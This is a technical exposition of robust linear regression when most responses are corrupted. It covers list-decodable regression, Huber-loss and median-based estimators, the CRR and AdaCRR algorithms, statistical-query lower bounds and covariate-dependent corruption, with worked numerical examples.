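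Covariates that are always 0 or 1 can violate the condition. If both values are equally likely, two coefficient vectors that differ only in their first entry predict the same response on the half of the rows where the first covariate is 0. Karmalkar and colleagues proved that for some distributions of this kind, no algorithm can guarantee a useful list with fewer than d entries.

They also gave the first polynomial-time algorithm, at the same time as Raghavendra and Yau. For a fixed accuracy and Gaussian covariates, it needs (d/α)^O(1/α⁴) observations and (d/α)^O(1/α⁸) steps. If a quarter of the data are genuine (α = 1/4), 1/α⁴ is 256 and 1/α⁸ is 65,536, so the running time is polynomial in d but too long to be practical.

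Part of this computational burden seems unavoidable. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2021 that an SQ algorithm needs an enormous number of queries, an enormous list, or answers precise enough to correspond to at least σ·d^(c/√α) observations, for some constant c. In their hard example, the adversary adds outliers so that the covariates closely resemble standard Gaussian ones at each value of the response, and simple averages reveal almost nothing about β. The bound suggests that the exponent of d must grow as inliers become rarer, but 1/√α grows far more slowly than 1/α⁴, so there may be room for much better algorithms. *List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* (2025) states a running time that is nearly linear in the data size plus a term of about d³/α. This is compatible with the SQ bound only if the data set is enormous, the assumptions exclude the hard example, or the method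 falls outside the SQ model.

Extra structure in the data can help. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (2022) assumes that observations arrive in groups, such as several readings from each sensor, and that a fraction α of the groups are entirely genuine. According to *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025), the hardness result motivated this setting. An analyst with a list can also choose from it using very little trusted data. In the ten-point example, one verified observation of y = 10 at x = 5 is enough to pick the slope of 2.

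## How can regression find the truth when most responses are corrupted?

If the errors are independent of the covariates, the corrupted rows can't form a second line, however many there are. A fairly ordinary method can then recover β from mostly corrupted data. d'Orsi and colleagues proved this for the Huber-loss estimator, which is like least squares except that a large residual counts in proportion to its size instead of its square.

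They use the design-oblivious model described earlier, y = x·β + η, where η combines ordinary noise and corruption and is at most 1 in size for inliers. The covariates are independent standard Gaussians. If n is at least a constant times d/α², the estimate β̂ satisfies

‖β̂ − β‖² ≤ C·d/(α²n)

with probability at least 1 − 2^(−d), where C is another constant. The adversary may coordinate the corrupted errors with one another in any way. With ten covariates, a million observations and only 1% inliers, d/(α²n) is 0.1.

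### One covariate

With a single covariate, the median of the slopes y/x is enough. Dividing the model by x gives

y/x = β + η/x.

A standard Gaussian x is equally likely to be positive or negative, and η is independent of its sign. Even if the adversary makes every error +1,000, η/x is positive in about half of the rows and negative in the rest. The corrupted ratios therefore fall above or below β like tosses of a fair coin, and their effects on the median almost cancel out.

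The remaining error depends on how far the tosses are from an even split. With 10,000 observations and α = 0.1, the number of ratios above β typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, since the standard deviation of the number of heads in n coin tosses is √n/2. If 5,050 ratios are above β, the median is also above β, with 50 ratios in between. If the inlier errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the 1,000 inliers have about 400 ratios per unit of distance near β, so the median is within about 50/400 = 0.125 of β. Any corrupted ratios in between only shorten this distance.

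In general the imbalance is about √n/2 and the inliers supply about 0.4αn ratios per unit, so the error is about

(√n/2) / (0.4αn) = 1.25/(α√n).

The corrupted rows add to the imbalance only in proportion to the square root of their number, while the density of inliers grows in proportion to n. The median can therefore be close to the truth even when most rows are corrupted. With a million observations and 1% inliers, the imbalance is about 500 and the density is about 4,000 per unit, so their ratio is again 0.125.

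The calculation assumed that the inlier errors were spread out. If they all equaled +1, the inlier ratios would be β + 1/x, which are close to β only when x is very large. In the example with 10,000 observations, the median would then be off by about 0.6. To prevent this, d'Orsi and colleagues first add standard Gaussian noise to every response, which spreads the inliers around β but worsens the error bound by a constant factor. They also drop the rows where x is between −1/2 and 1/2, because dividing by a small covariate magnifies the noise. With these two steps, the squared error is of order 1/(α²n) for any errors that meet the theorem's conditions.

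### Errors that depend on the sign of x

The argument works only if η/x is equally likely to be positive or negative. An adversary can violate this condition with one bit of information per row, the sign of x, by giving each corrupted error the same sign. Every corrupted η/x is then positive. With α = 0.1, at least 90% of the ratios lie above β, and the adversary can make the median arbitrarily large.

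Even a minority of such errors biases the median ratio, and more data doesn't remove the bias. If 20% of the responses have huge errors with the same sign as x, their ratios make up 20 of the 50 percentage points above the median. Inliers make up the other 30, out of 80 in total, so 62.5% of the inlier ratios lie below the median instead of half. With inlier errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the median is about 0.31 too high.

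Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding rate for median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals. When a corrupted response may depend on its own covariate, the error is of order σ(1/√n + ε), so the method is inconsistent unless ε tends to zero, though a modified version is consistent for small ε. They also write that the oblivious model "has quite restricted implications in practice", which seems fair for deliberate attacks.

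Recovery also depends on the covariates. In the earlier ten-point example, every x was positive and every error was negative, so even after the errors were shuffled, all five bad ratios fell below the true slope of 2. Gaussian covariates with mean zero avoid this problem, but an intercept does not, because its covariate equals 1 in every row. If the adversary adds 1,000 to most responses, the data look the same as if the intercept were 1,000 higher and a minority of responses were 1,000 too low. If the design includes an intercept, the errors must therefore have a median of zero.

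### The Huber loss

With several covariates there is no single ratio to take the median of, and most high-dimensional versions of the median are hard to compute. The Huber loss is a practical substitute. For a residual t, d'Orsi and colleagues use

Φ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ 2, and 2|t| − 2 otherwise.

Its derivative is

Φ′(t) = t if |t| ≤ 2, and otherwise 2 or −2, with the sign of t.

The Huber loss has a second derivative of 1 when |t| is below 2 and 0 when |t| is above 2. In the example with the missing decimal point, the bad response had a residual of 89 from the true line. This residual adds 176 to the Huber loss, which has a derivative of 2 there. Under the loss t²/2, it would add about 3,960, with a derivative of 89.

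The estimate β̂ is the vector b that minimizes the average loss

f(b) = (1/n) Σ Φ(yᵢ − xᵢ·b).

This function is convex, so its minimum can be found in polynomial time. The analyst doesn't need to know α or which rows are inliers. However, the switch at 2 assumes that inlier errors are at most about 1. If they are at most σ, the analyst must first divide the responses by a reasonable estimate of σ, and d'Orsi and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the analyst can always get one from the data alone.

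The proof compares the slope of f at the true β with its curvature there. If f were a parabola with slope g at β and curvature κ, its lowest point would be g/κ away. So β̂ is close to β if the slope is small and the curvature is large.

**The slope.** At b = β the residuals are exactly the errors ηᵢ, so the gradient (the vector of slopes in all d directions) is

∇f(β) = −(1/n) Σ Φ′(ηᵢ)·xᵢ.

Because the errors are fixed and the covariates are independent Gaussians with mean zero, the gradient is also Gaussian with mean zero. Each of its d entries has variance (1/n²) Σ Φ′(ηᵢ)², which is at most 4/n because |Φ′| never exceeds 2. A corrupted row with an error of a billion adds no more to this variance than a row with an error of 2. The length of the gradient is therefore at most about 2√(d/n).

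This step needs the errors to be independent of the covariates. If the errors had the same signs as the first covariate, the first entries of the terms Φ′(ηᵢ)xᵢ would all have the same sign and could not cancel. With large errors in a fraction ε of the rows, the first entry of the gradient would have size about 1.6ε, and more data would not shrink it.

The curvature (second derivative) of f at b in the direction of a unit vector u is the sum of (xᵢ·u)² over the rows with residuals between −2 and 2, divided by n. At the true β, all αn inliers are in this range. Since (xᵢ·u)² averages 1, the curvature is at least about α. Rows with errors between 1 and 2 add to it, and rows with larger errors contribute nothing.

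The adversary chooses the inlier rows without seeing the design, so their covariates are an ordinary Gaussian sample. An adversary who could see the design might corrupt every row with large covariates and leave only the rows where x is close to zero, which carry little information about β.

Curvature at a single point isn't enough, since the estimate lies some distance away. Moving from β to β + u changes the residual of row i from ηᵢ to ηᵢ − xᵢ·u. An inlier has an error of at most 1, so it stays in the quadratic range as long as xᵢ·u is at most 1 in size. (This is why the loss switches at 2, while the inliers are bounded by 1.) For each pair η and h, this gives the inequality

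Φ(η + h) − Φ(η) − Φ′(η)·h ≥ h²/2 whenever |η| ≤ 1 and |h| ≤ 1.

The left side is never negative, because Φ is convex, so the proof can simply discard all the other rows.

If u is fixed and has length 1/6, then xᵢ·u is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/6, and exceeding 1 is a six-sigma event. But the estimate depends on the data, so the bound has to hold for every short u at once, including those that point along some row's covariates. In 100 dimensions a row has length about 10, so a u of length 1/6 pointing the same way gives xᵢ·u ≈ 1.7. Earlier analyses avoided this by limiting u to a length of about 1/√d, so that no inlier could leave the quadratic range, but the required sample size then grows with d².

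d'Orsi and colleagues allow a few inliers to leave. They show that, for every u at once, the half-percent of inliers with the largest values of (xᵢ·u)² account for at most 0.18·αn‖u‖² of the sum, while all the inliers together account for at least 0.81·αn‖u‖². When u is no longer than 1/6, the first bound also implies that every other inlier has |xᵢ·u| ≤ 1. At least 0.63·αn‖u‖² therefore remains, and the curvature is of order α everywhere within distance 1/6 of β. This property is called *local strong convexity*. It can't hold globally, because far from β nearly all residuals are on the linear part of the loss.

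**The ratio.** Write g for the length of the gradient at β, κ for the curvature bound and u for β̂ − β. Because β̂ minimizes f, its loss is no higher than that of β. If u is no longer than 1/6, then

0 ≥ f(β̂) − f(β) ≥ −g‖u‖ + (κ/2)‖u‖²,

so ‖u‖ ≤ 2g/κ. With g about √(d/n) and κ about α, the error is of order √(d/n)/α, and squaring it gives d/(α²n).

The remaining case is that β̂ lies more than 1/6 from β. By convexity, the loss at every point on the line segment from β to β̂ is at most its value at β. The point on that segment at distance exactly 1/6 from β therefore satisfies the same inequality, which puts it within 2g/κ of β. This is a contradiction when 2g/κ is below 1/6, which holds because the theorem's sample-size condition makes n at least a large enough multiple of d/α².

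The median's error is also a "slope" divided by a "curvature". The slope is the imbalance of coin tosses, and the curvature is the density of inlier ratios near β.

### An example with ten covariates

Ignoring constants, if d = 10 and α = 0.1, then d/α² = 1,000, so the sample size n must be well above 1,000. With n = 100,000, there are 10,000 inliers and 90,000 corrupted responses. The squared error is then d/(α²n) = 0.01, so β̂ is about 0.1 from β.

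Under the same model, d'Orsi and colleagues put the error of least squares at order √d·‖η‖/n, where ‖η‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the responses. If the 90,000 corrupted errors all have size 1,000, then ‖η‖ is 300,000, and least squares misses β by about 9.5. The table compares the two methods for other sample sizes and response errors, again ignoring constant factors.

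| Observations | Huber loss, errors of any size | Least squares, errors of 10 | Least squares, errors of 1,000 | Least squares, errors of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 9.5 | 9,500 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 0.030 | 3.0 | 3,000 |

Least squares also improves with more data, because oblivious errors average out even under squared loss. It is consistent if the size of the errors stays fixed as the sample grows. But when the errors are 1,000, it would need about 900 million observations to get within 0.1 of β, and an adversary can always choose larger errors.

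The Huber column is close to the least-squares column for errors of size 10, which is 1/α here. However large the errors are, the Huber-loss estimator does about as well as least squares would if every error had size 1/α. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/α is a permitted form of corruption, so in general no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

An analyst who knew which 10,000 rows were good could run least squares on those alone and get a squared error of about d/(αn) = 0.001. Not knowing which rows are good multiplies the squared error by 1/α, which is ten here.

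The constants are large. For a failure probability of 1%, the explicit version of the theorem requires about 4.1 million observations in this example to guarantee a squared error of at most 0.05. This is probably very pessimistic, because the ratio of slope to curvature, 2√(d/n)/α, suggests an error of about 0.2 with only 100,000 observations.

### Absolute loss and a stream of data

The absolute value of the residual also works as a loss. *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the l1 loss* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2020) studies this loss, which is linear in the size of the residual and, unlike the Huber loss, has no switching point to tune. In the paper's model, the noise is independent and additive, and each corruption is added to Gaussian noise of variance σ².

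The absolute loss has a kink at zero and no curvature anywhere else, so the proof for the Huber loss doesn't carry over directly. But averaging over Gaussian covariates and noise smooths out the kink. Without corruption, the expected loss of a candidate b is

√(2/π)·√(σ² + ‖b − β‖²)

for standard Gaussian covariates. This is roughly quadratic near β and linear far away, much like the Huber loss. With corruption the formula is longer, but the gradient at β is still zero. It is the average of −sign(noise + corruption)·x, and independence lets that average split into a product in which one factor is the average of x, which is zero.

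The curvature at β is √(2/π)/σ times an effective inlier fraction. Uncorrupted rows count fully toward this fraction, and a row with corruption c counts with weight exp(−c²/2σ²). That weight is about 0.61 for a corruption of σ, 0.14 for 2σ and 0.01 for 3σ. Small changes to 90% of the responses therefore do much less harm than large changes to the same number.

Pesme and Flammarion minimize the loss by stochastic gradient descent, which processes one observation at a time. After each observation, the algorithm multiplies x by the sign of the residual and a small step size, then adds the result to the current estimate. The final answer is the average of all the estimates. The algorithm never stores the data set and doesn't require σ or ε as inputs. The main term in its squared prediction error is of order σ²d/n divided by the square of the effective inlier fraction, which is the same dependence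 as for the Huber loss.

Experiments tested the method on synthetic data with more than half of the responses corrupted. A quarter of all responses had an error of 1,000, another quarter had an error of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), and the remaining corrupted responses had errors between 1 and 10. All the errors were positive, so any symmetry had to come from the covariates. The absolute loss performed nearly as well as an oracle that ran least squares on only the clean rows, while the squared loss was "not competitive at all".

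The Huber loss did equally well when its switching point was well tuned. A switching point five times too large made it converge slowly to a worse answer, while one five times too small only slowed it down. These experiments support the theory under its own assumptions, since the data came from the model the theorem describes. They provide little evidence about real data, where errors may be related to the covariates.

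### Medians one coordinate at a time

The median of ratios also extends to many covariates, and d'Orsi and colleagues turned it into an algorithm whose running time is proportional to nd, the size of the data set. For coordinate j, divide each response by that row's jth covariate:

y/xⱼ = βⱼ + (contribution of the other covariates + η)/xⱼ.

The other covariates are independent of xⱼ, so their contribution behaves like extra noise, and the ratios are still symmetric around βⱼ. The median of the ratios therefore estimates βⱼ, and repeating this for every coordinate gives an estimate of the whole vector.

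A single pass is not accurate if β is long. The contribution of the other covariates has a standard deviation of up to ‖β‖, which spreads the inlier ratios over a width of about √(1 + ‖β‖²) and lowers their density near βⱼ by the same factor. The squared error, summed over all coordinates, is of order

(1 + ‖β‖²)·d·log d/(α²n).

The log d factor appears because all d medians must be accurate at once. If ‖β‖ is 1,000, this error is about a million times larger than for β near zero.

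But even a poor estimate makes the problem easier. Subtracting x·β̂ from each response leaves a regression with the same errors η and a new coefficient vector, β − β̂, which is shorter than β. The algorithm repeats this until the remaining vector is short:

1. Choose an upper bound Δ that is at least 3(1 + ‖β‖), and split the rows at random into about ln Δ batches. The last batch gets half of the rows, and the others share the rest equally.
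2. On the first batch, add the Gaussian noise as before. For each coordinate j, take the median of y/xⱼ over the rows where xⱼ is at least 1/2 in size.
3. On the next batch, subtract the predictions of the current estimate from the responses, take medians again and add the result to the estimate.
4. Continue through the last batch and return the total.

If each batch has at least a constant times d·log d/α² rows (and slightly more when Δ is enormous), the squared distance to β after each round is at most a tenth of its previous value plus 0.1. For ‖β‖ = 1,000, the bound on the squared distance starts at 1,000,000, drops to about 100,000 and then 10,000, and is below 1 after seven rounds. The spread from the other covariates is then no larger than the noise. The final round uses half of the data and reduces the squared error to order d·log d/(α²n), which is the Huber-loss rate apart from the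 logarithm.

Each round needs fresh rows because the current estimate β̂ depends on the covariates and errors of the rows that produced it. If the algorithm reused those rows, the remaining vector β − β̂ would no longer be independent of them, and the ratios might be skewed to one side, as they are when an adversary knows the sign of x. On a new batch, β − β̂ is a fixed vector, so the original argument still applies.

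The median algorithm is fast, but it adds a logarithmic factor and needs Δ. Least squares can supply Δ, even though it would be a terrible final answer. Suppose there are a million observations, again with d = 10 and α = 0.1, and the corrupted errors are all of size 1 million. Least squares on half of the rows misses β by about 4,200 (ignoring constants). The median algorithm can subtract that fit from the other half and start from there. It then needs only about ten batches, because the number of batches grows with the logarithm of the starting distance from β.

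## How much data and computation does regression under oblivious corruption need?

The Huber-loss estimator needs about d/α² observations, which earlier methods either exceeded or matched only when inliers were fairly common. The error rate itself is much older. Pollard (1991), in *Asymptotics for Least Absolute Deviation Regression Estimators*, gave a direct proof that minimizing the sum of absolute residuals produces an error in β that is approximately Gaussian in large samples. A 1998 paper by Knight recalls the classical formula. If the errors have median zero, the covariance matrix of √n(β̂ − β) tends to

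C⁻¹ / (4λ²),

where C is the limit of XᵀX/n for the design X, and λ is the density of the errors at zero.

Corruption enters this formula only through λ. If the inlier errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the corrupted ones are all larger, then λ = α/2. With standard Gaussian covariates, C is the identity matrix, so the squared error is about d/(4λ²n) = d/(α²n), the same as the modern rate. But the classical theorem holds d and the error distribution fixed while n tends to infinity, so it does not establish whether, for example, a million observations are enough with 100 covariates and 1% inliers.

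In *Convergence of the Huber Regression M-Estimate in the Presence of Dense Outliers* (2014), Tsakonas, Jaldén and colleagues proved that the Huber-loss estimator converges at rate 1/√n for Gaussian designs, even when the corrupted fraction is close to one. According to d'Orsi and colleagues, that analysis requires about d²/α² samples, or about 100 million when d = 100 and α = 0.01. The dependence on d is quadratic because the analysis controls the curvature of the loss only within about 1/√d of β, so the estimate's error, about √(d/n)/α, must be smaller than 1/√d.

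### Correcting the responses

The next two advances used repeated least squares, which takes little computation. *Consistent Robust Regression* (Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2017) introduced CRR, an algorithm that maintains an estimate of the error in each response. It subtracts these estimates from the responses, fits least squares to the result and measures how far each original response lies from the fit. It then uses the k largest gaps as the new estimates and sets the rest to zero.

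Here is CRR with k = 1 on the five observations with the missing decimal point:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at the fifth error | 0 | 48.5 | 70.5 | 80.5 | 85.1 | 88.9 |
| Fitted slope | 10.10 | 5.70 | 3.69 | 2.78 | 2.37 | 2.02 |

The limit is the least-squares slope of the four good points. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that limit by 25/55, or about 0.45, because the sum of x² is 55 and the fifth observation contributes 25 of it. In a large sample without extreme covariates, a single observation contributes a tiny share of the sum.

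The proof of consistency has two stages. In the first, the error falls to the order of σ, the limit of the guarantees for earlier thresholding methods. In the second, because the corruption is independent of the design, each round multiplies the error by at most 0.91 and adds a term of order σ√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The error therefore settles near the usual least-squares rate.

Bhatia and colleagues overlook the Huber loss when they call CRR the first efficient estimator proven consistent with a constant fraction of corrupted responses. Tsakonas and colleagues had already analyzed that loss, which is convex. However, CRR needs a sample that grows only linearly with d. Its theorem allows at most one corrupted response in 20,000, but that limit comes from a proof designed for simplicity, and CRR withstood far more corruption in experiments.

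Those experiments used synthetic Gaussian data, with errors between 10 and 20 added to randomly chosen responses. The estimate's distance from β fell at roughly the predicted rate of 1/√n. CRR was about as accurate as the 2015 algorithm that refits on the rows with the smallest residuals. With 1,000 covariates it was up to five times faster, because it uses the same rows every round instead of processing a new subset.

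### A cutoff where few residuals lie

Keeping or correcting a fixed number of rows can fail when most responses are corrupt. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one Gaussian covariate, a true slope of zero and no noise. The adversary corrupts 80% of the responses by adding 1 to each. The 2015 algorithm keeps the 20% of rows with the smallest residuals, and from some starting slopes it never reaches the true slope. For instance, a line of slope 1 passes close to the corrupted points with x near 1, so the algorithm keeps those rows, and refitting to them gives nearly the same line. In a simulation with a million observations, the algorithm failed from several starting points.

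Their own algorithm, AdaCRR, chooses its cutoff from the data. It starts with least squares on one batch of rows and then uses a fresh batch of m rows in each round:

1. Sort the rows into bins of equal width by the size of their residuals. The width depends on the noise level and a bound on the current error in β, and is large enough to put all the inliers in the first bin.
2. Find the first bin j that holds fewer than γm/(j·log m) rows, where γ is a number above 1.
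3. Keep every row below that bin and drop every row above it. For each row inside the bin, draw a random cutoff near the middle, and keep the row if its residual is smaller.
4. Fit least squares to the rows that remain, then repeat with narrower bins.

Some bin must have this few rows. If each of the first m bins met the threshold, together they would hold more than m rows, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m exceeds log m.

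The cutoff must fall in a nearly empty bin because the rows close to it cause the bias. A row stays if its error is far below the cutoff and is removed if its error is far above it, regardless of its covariates. Near the cutoff, whether a row stays depends on its covariates, so the remaining errors are no longer independent of the covariates and tend to support the current, wrong estimate.

The random cutoff limits the bias from each such row to roughly its error divided by the bin width, times the current error in β. In bin j that ratio is about j, while the bin holds at most about γm/(j·log m) rows. The j cancels, which leaves a total bias of order γm/log m times the current error. Least squares divides this by the number of rows it keeps, which is at least αm. Each round therefore multiplies the error in β by a factor of order

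γ / (α·log m).

This factor is below one only if α exceeds a multiple of 1/log n. With 1% inliers, even if the multiple were 1, log n would have to be at least 100, which means an n of about 10⁴³ or more. The theorem requires still more inliers, a fraction above a multiple of 1/log log n, to get the optimal error rate up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm is fast because the number of rounds grows only with log n. Suggala and colleagues estimate that standard methods for the Huber loss take time proportional to n^1.25. They compared the methods on synthetic data, measuring how far the estimates were from β as the sample size and the corrupted fraction varied. Without noise, AdaCRR had the smallest errors and tolerated the most corruption. With noise of variance 1, the Huber loss was competitive in accuracy, but AdaCRR could converge up to 100 times faster. AdaCRR had the advantage of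 receiving twice the true noise level as an input, but they tuned its competitors carefully and left AdaCRR at default settings.

d'Orsi and colleagues then returned to the Huber loss and removed both restrictions, the quadratic sample size and the logarithmic limit on α. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors from the sample sizes.

| Source | Method | Inlier fraction allowed | Observations | For d = 100 and α = 0.01 |
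|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollard, 1991 | absolute loss | any fixed α | no explicit number | unknown |
| Tsakonas and colleagues, 2014 | Huber loss | any fixed α | d²/α² | 100 million |
| Bhatia and colleagues, 2017 | CRR | at least 99.995% | d | not covered |
| Suggala and colleagues, 2019 | AdaCRR | above a multiple of 1/log n | d/α² | not covered at realistic n |
| d'Orsi and colleagues, 2020 | Huber loss | may shrink as a power of n | d/α² | 1 million |

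### Designs that hide a coefficient

Gaussian covariates spread the information about every coefficient over all the rows, but other designs may not. Suppose a data set of a million patients includes a covariate that equals 1 for the only patient who took a certain drug and 0 for everyone else. The other 999,999 rows contain no information about the drug's effect, so if that patient's response has an error of 1,000, the data look the same as if the effect were 1,000 larger and the response were clean. An adversary that doesn't know who took the drug can still corrupt that patient's response with probability 99% by corrupting a random 99% of the rows.

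With 100 such patients, the chance that all their responses are corrupt is 37%, and with about 460 it falls to 1%. Every coefficient therefore has to affect at least on the order of 1/α rows. d'Orsi and colleagues also prove a version of this for combinations of coefficients.

Their positive result requires the design to be more spread out. Changing the coefficients by u changes the n predictions by the vector v = Xu, and these vectors form the *column span* of the design. In the drug example, changing the drug's coefficient changes only one prediction, so v has one nonzero entry. A design is *well-spread* if no v in its column span has nearly all of its squared length on any set of about d/α² rows. The condition also requires n to be larger than about d/α², because a set of all n rows contains the full squared length of v.

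A related classical condition, which appears in the formula that Knight recalls, is that the largest *leverage* of any row must tend to zero. The leverage of a row x is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, the largest share of squared length that any vector v in the column span can have on that row. The only patient who took the drug has leverage 1, while a typical row of a Gaussian design has leverage d/n. The share of v on a set of rows is at most the sum of their leverages, so for fixed d and α the classical condition implies the newer one once n is large enough. The newer condition is useful because it applies at a given sample size.

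The theorem for well-spread designs treats the covariates as fixed, so their random signs can no longer make the errors cancel. The cancellation must come from the errors instead, so they must be independent and symmetric around zero. Each must also have absolute value at most 1 with probability at least α. Under these conditions, the Huber-loss estimator has an average squared prediction error of order d/(α²n). The theorem does not cover an adversary who gives every corrupted response an error of +1,000, because those errors are not symmetric.

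### The cost of noise among the inliers

When the inliers have ordinary noise, d/α² observations are necessary up to a constant factor, because the permitted corruptions include Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of order 1/α. For α = 0.01, the standard deviation can be 80. Least squares then has a squared error of about 6,400·d/n, and even an analyst who knows the error distribution can't do much better. With 100 covariates, guaranteeing an average squared error below 1 takes about 640,000 observations.

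If the inliers have no noise, this argument no longer applies, because a Gaussian error is never exactly zero. The number of observations needed to identify β then falls to about d/α. Suppose the sample contains more than d inliers, all of which β fits exactly. Another vector b can also fit d rows exactly, since d equations determine d unknowns. To fit one more row, x·(b − β) would have to equal that row's error, which has probability zero when the covariates are Gaussian and independent of the errors. So β is the only vector that fits more than d rows exactly. With d = 100 and α = 0.01, slightly more than 10,000 observations are enough to identify it.

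Finding β is much harder. An analyst could pick 100 rows at random, solve for the coefficients and check whether any other row fits, but this works only if all 100 rows are inliers, which has probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰. Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2025 paper on noiseless regression describes an alternative that tries every vector on a fine grid and picks the one with the largest share of residuals near zero. This method needs about d/α observations, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with d.

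### Errors on an evenly spaced grid

Diakonikolas and colleagues found evidence that the factor 1/α² in the sample size of known fast algorithms cannot be removed without making them slower. They used corruption drawn from a *discrete Gaussian*, which is exactly zero with probability α but otherwise behaves like Gaussian noise. Its values are the multiples of a spacing s, with probabilities proportional to the height of a bell curve at those values. With a standard deviation of 1 and s = 0.025, the errors are 0, ±0.025, ±0.05 and so on, and about 1% of them are exactly zero.

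Averages barely distinguish this distribution from a continuous Gaussian, because the gap between their low-order moments shrinks like exp(−c/s²) for some constant c, and 1/s² is 1,600 here. Under continuous Gaussian noise, no algorithm, however long it runs, can detect a coefficient vector of length ρ with far fewer than √d/ρ² observations. The aim of the proof is to extend this limit to the discrete errors for algorithms that use only averages.

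The proof considers the problem of detecting whether the responses are independent of the covariates or follow y = ρ(v·x) + z, where v is an unknown direction and z is a discrete Gaussian error with spacing s. In the second case, each response restricts v·x to evenly spaced values s/ρ apart. An analyst who looked along v would see this grid immediately, but it blurs in every other direction, and there are too many directions to try. ρ must exceed s by a logarithmic factor, because otherwise averages would reveal the grid.

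An estimator with an error below ρ/4 would solve this detection problem. The analyst splits the data into two halves, rotates the covariates of the second half at random, runs the estimator on each half, and then undoes the rotation on the second estimate. The two estimates point in similar directions if there is a signal, while the second points in a random direction if there is none.

Setting s and ρ close to α shows that any SQ algorithm with polynomially many queries needs the precision of √d/α² observations, up to logarithmic factors. The exhaustive grid search is also an SQ algorithm, so the model doesn't rule out reaching d/α with enough queries.

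The table shows the three sample sizes for α = 0.01, without constants and logarithms.

| Covariates d | Enough with unlimited time, d/α | SQ bound for fast algorithms, √d/α² | Known fast algorithms, d/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 100 million |

The bound exceeds d/α only when α is below 1/√d, so with 10,000 covariates and 1% inliers it gives no evidence that fast algorithms need extra data. The gap between √d/α² and d/α² was still open when the paper appeared in October 2025. The paper conjectures that d/α² is correct. Its own construction can be solved efficiently with about √d/α² observations, so proving the conjecture requires a different one.

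The evidence also has the usual weakness of SQ bounds for problems without noise. All the errors in the hard example are exact multiples of s. Lattice reduction, an algebraic technique that works with individual observations, can sometimes recover hidden whole numbers from exact data, so this example may well be easy for an algorithm outside the SQ model. Such methods are fragile, and rounding the responses might defeat them, so the bound is better evidence about practical algorithms than about all fast algorithms.

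### Other covariates and nonlinear responses

Most of these guarantees assume Gaussian covariates or ones with similarly light tails. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that more recent work gives efficient estimators for arbitrary covariate distributions under mild conditions. One such result covers *generalized linear models*, in which a known function g transforms x·β:

y = g(x·β) + noise + corruption.

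Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2023) studied this model in *Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions*. They assume that the noise is Gaussian and that the corruption is independent of the covariates. The corruption equals zero with some minimum probability, which may be below one half. The goal is to predict g(x·β) accurately, since arbitrary covariates may not determine β itself.

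Even the predictions may be ambiguous. If another coefficient vector gives nearly the true predictions shifted by a constant A, the analyst can't tell whether A belongs to the model or to the corruption. This is a more general form of the intercept problem. When such a vector exists, the algorithm returns a short list of candidates, one of which is close to the truth. It returns a single answer if the design and g rule out such a vector, or if the analyst knows what fraction of the errors are negative.

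## What if a corrupted response may depend on its own covariates?

Under independent replacement, such as when a faulty sensor sometimes returns zero, the errors depend on the covariates even though no one designed them to. The median of the slopes y/x fails when most responses become zero, and a direct calculation shows median regression fails too.

### When most responses become zero

Suppose there is one standard normal covariate, the true slope β is positive, and a random fraction ε of the responses become zero. The analyst uses median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals. At a candidate slope b, a genuine row has residual (β − b)x + z, where z is the noise, and a zeroed row has residual −bx. Both are Gaussian with mean zero, and the average size of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. In a large sample, the average loss is therefore

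√(2/π) · [(1 − ε)√(σ² + (β − b)²) + ε|b|].

Without noise, the bracket is (1 − ε)|β − b| + ε|b|. Raising b from zero toward β lowers the first term by 1 − ε per unit and raises the second by ε, so if ε is above one half, the minimum is at b = 0, however steep the true line is. With a true slope of 2 and 60% of responses set to zero, the bracket equals 0.8 at b = 0 and 1.2 at b = 2.

With noise, even a minority of zeros biases the answer. For ε below one half, setting the derivative to zero gives

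b = β − σε/√(1 − 2ε),

or b = 0 if this is negative. If 20% of the responses are zero, the slope comes out 0.26σ too low. If 10% are zero, a true slope of 0.1σ comes out as exactly zero.

The data still determine β for any ε below one. We can see this by comparing the rows with x near 0 to the rows with x near 3. In both groups, a fraction ε of the responses come from the same replacement distribution Q, so subtracting one group's response distribution from the other's cancels Q and leaves 1 − ε times the difference between a bell curve centered at 3β and one centered at 0. In the example with 60% zeros, 40% of the probability is in a bump around 6, so 3β = 6 and the slope is 2. An analyst could delete exact zeros instead, but the subtraction also works when the replacements look like genuine responses.

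Least squares does better than median regression here. A replaced response is uncorrelated with x, so the average of xy is (1 − ε)β, and the least-squares slope tends to 0.8. An analyst who knows that 40% of the responses are genuine can divide this slope by 0.4 to recover β = 2.

### Keeping the rows with large covariates

Under covariate-dependent responses, the replacement distribution can be different at every x, so no subtraction removes it. The adversary's only handicap is that each response has the same probability ε of corruption. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper that this handicap is enough for consistency. For standard Gaussian covariates and small ε, the best achievable error is of order

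σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

where e is about 2.718 and keeps the logarithm from falling below 1. The second term shrinks as n grows, even if ε stays fixed.

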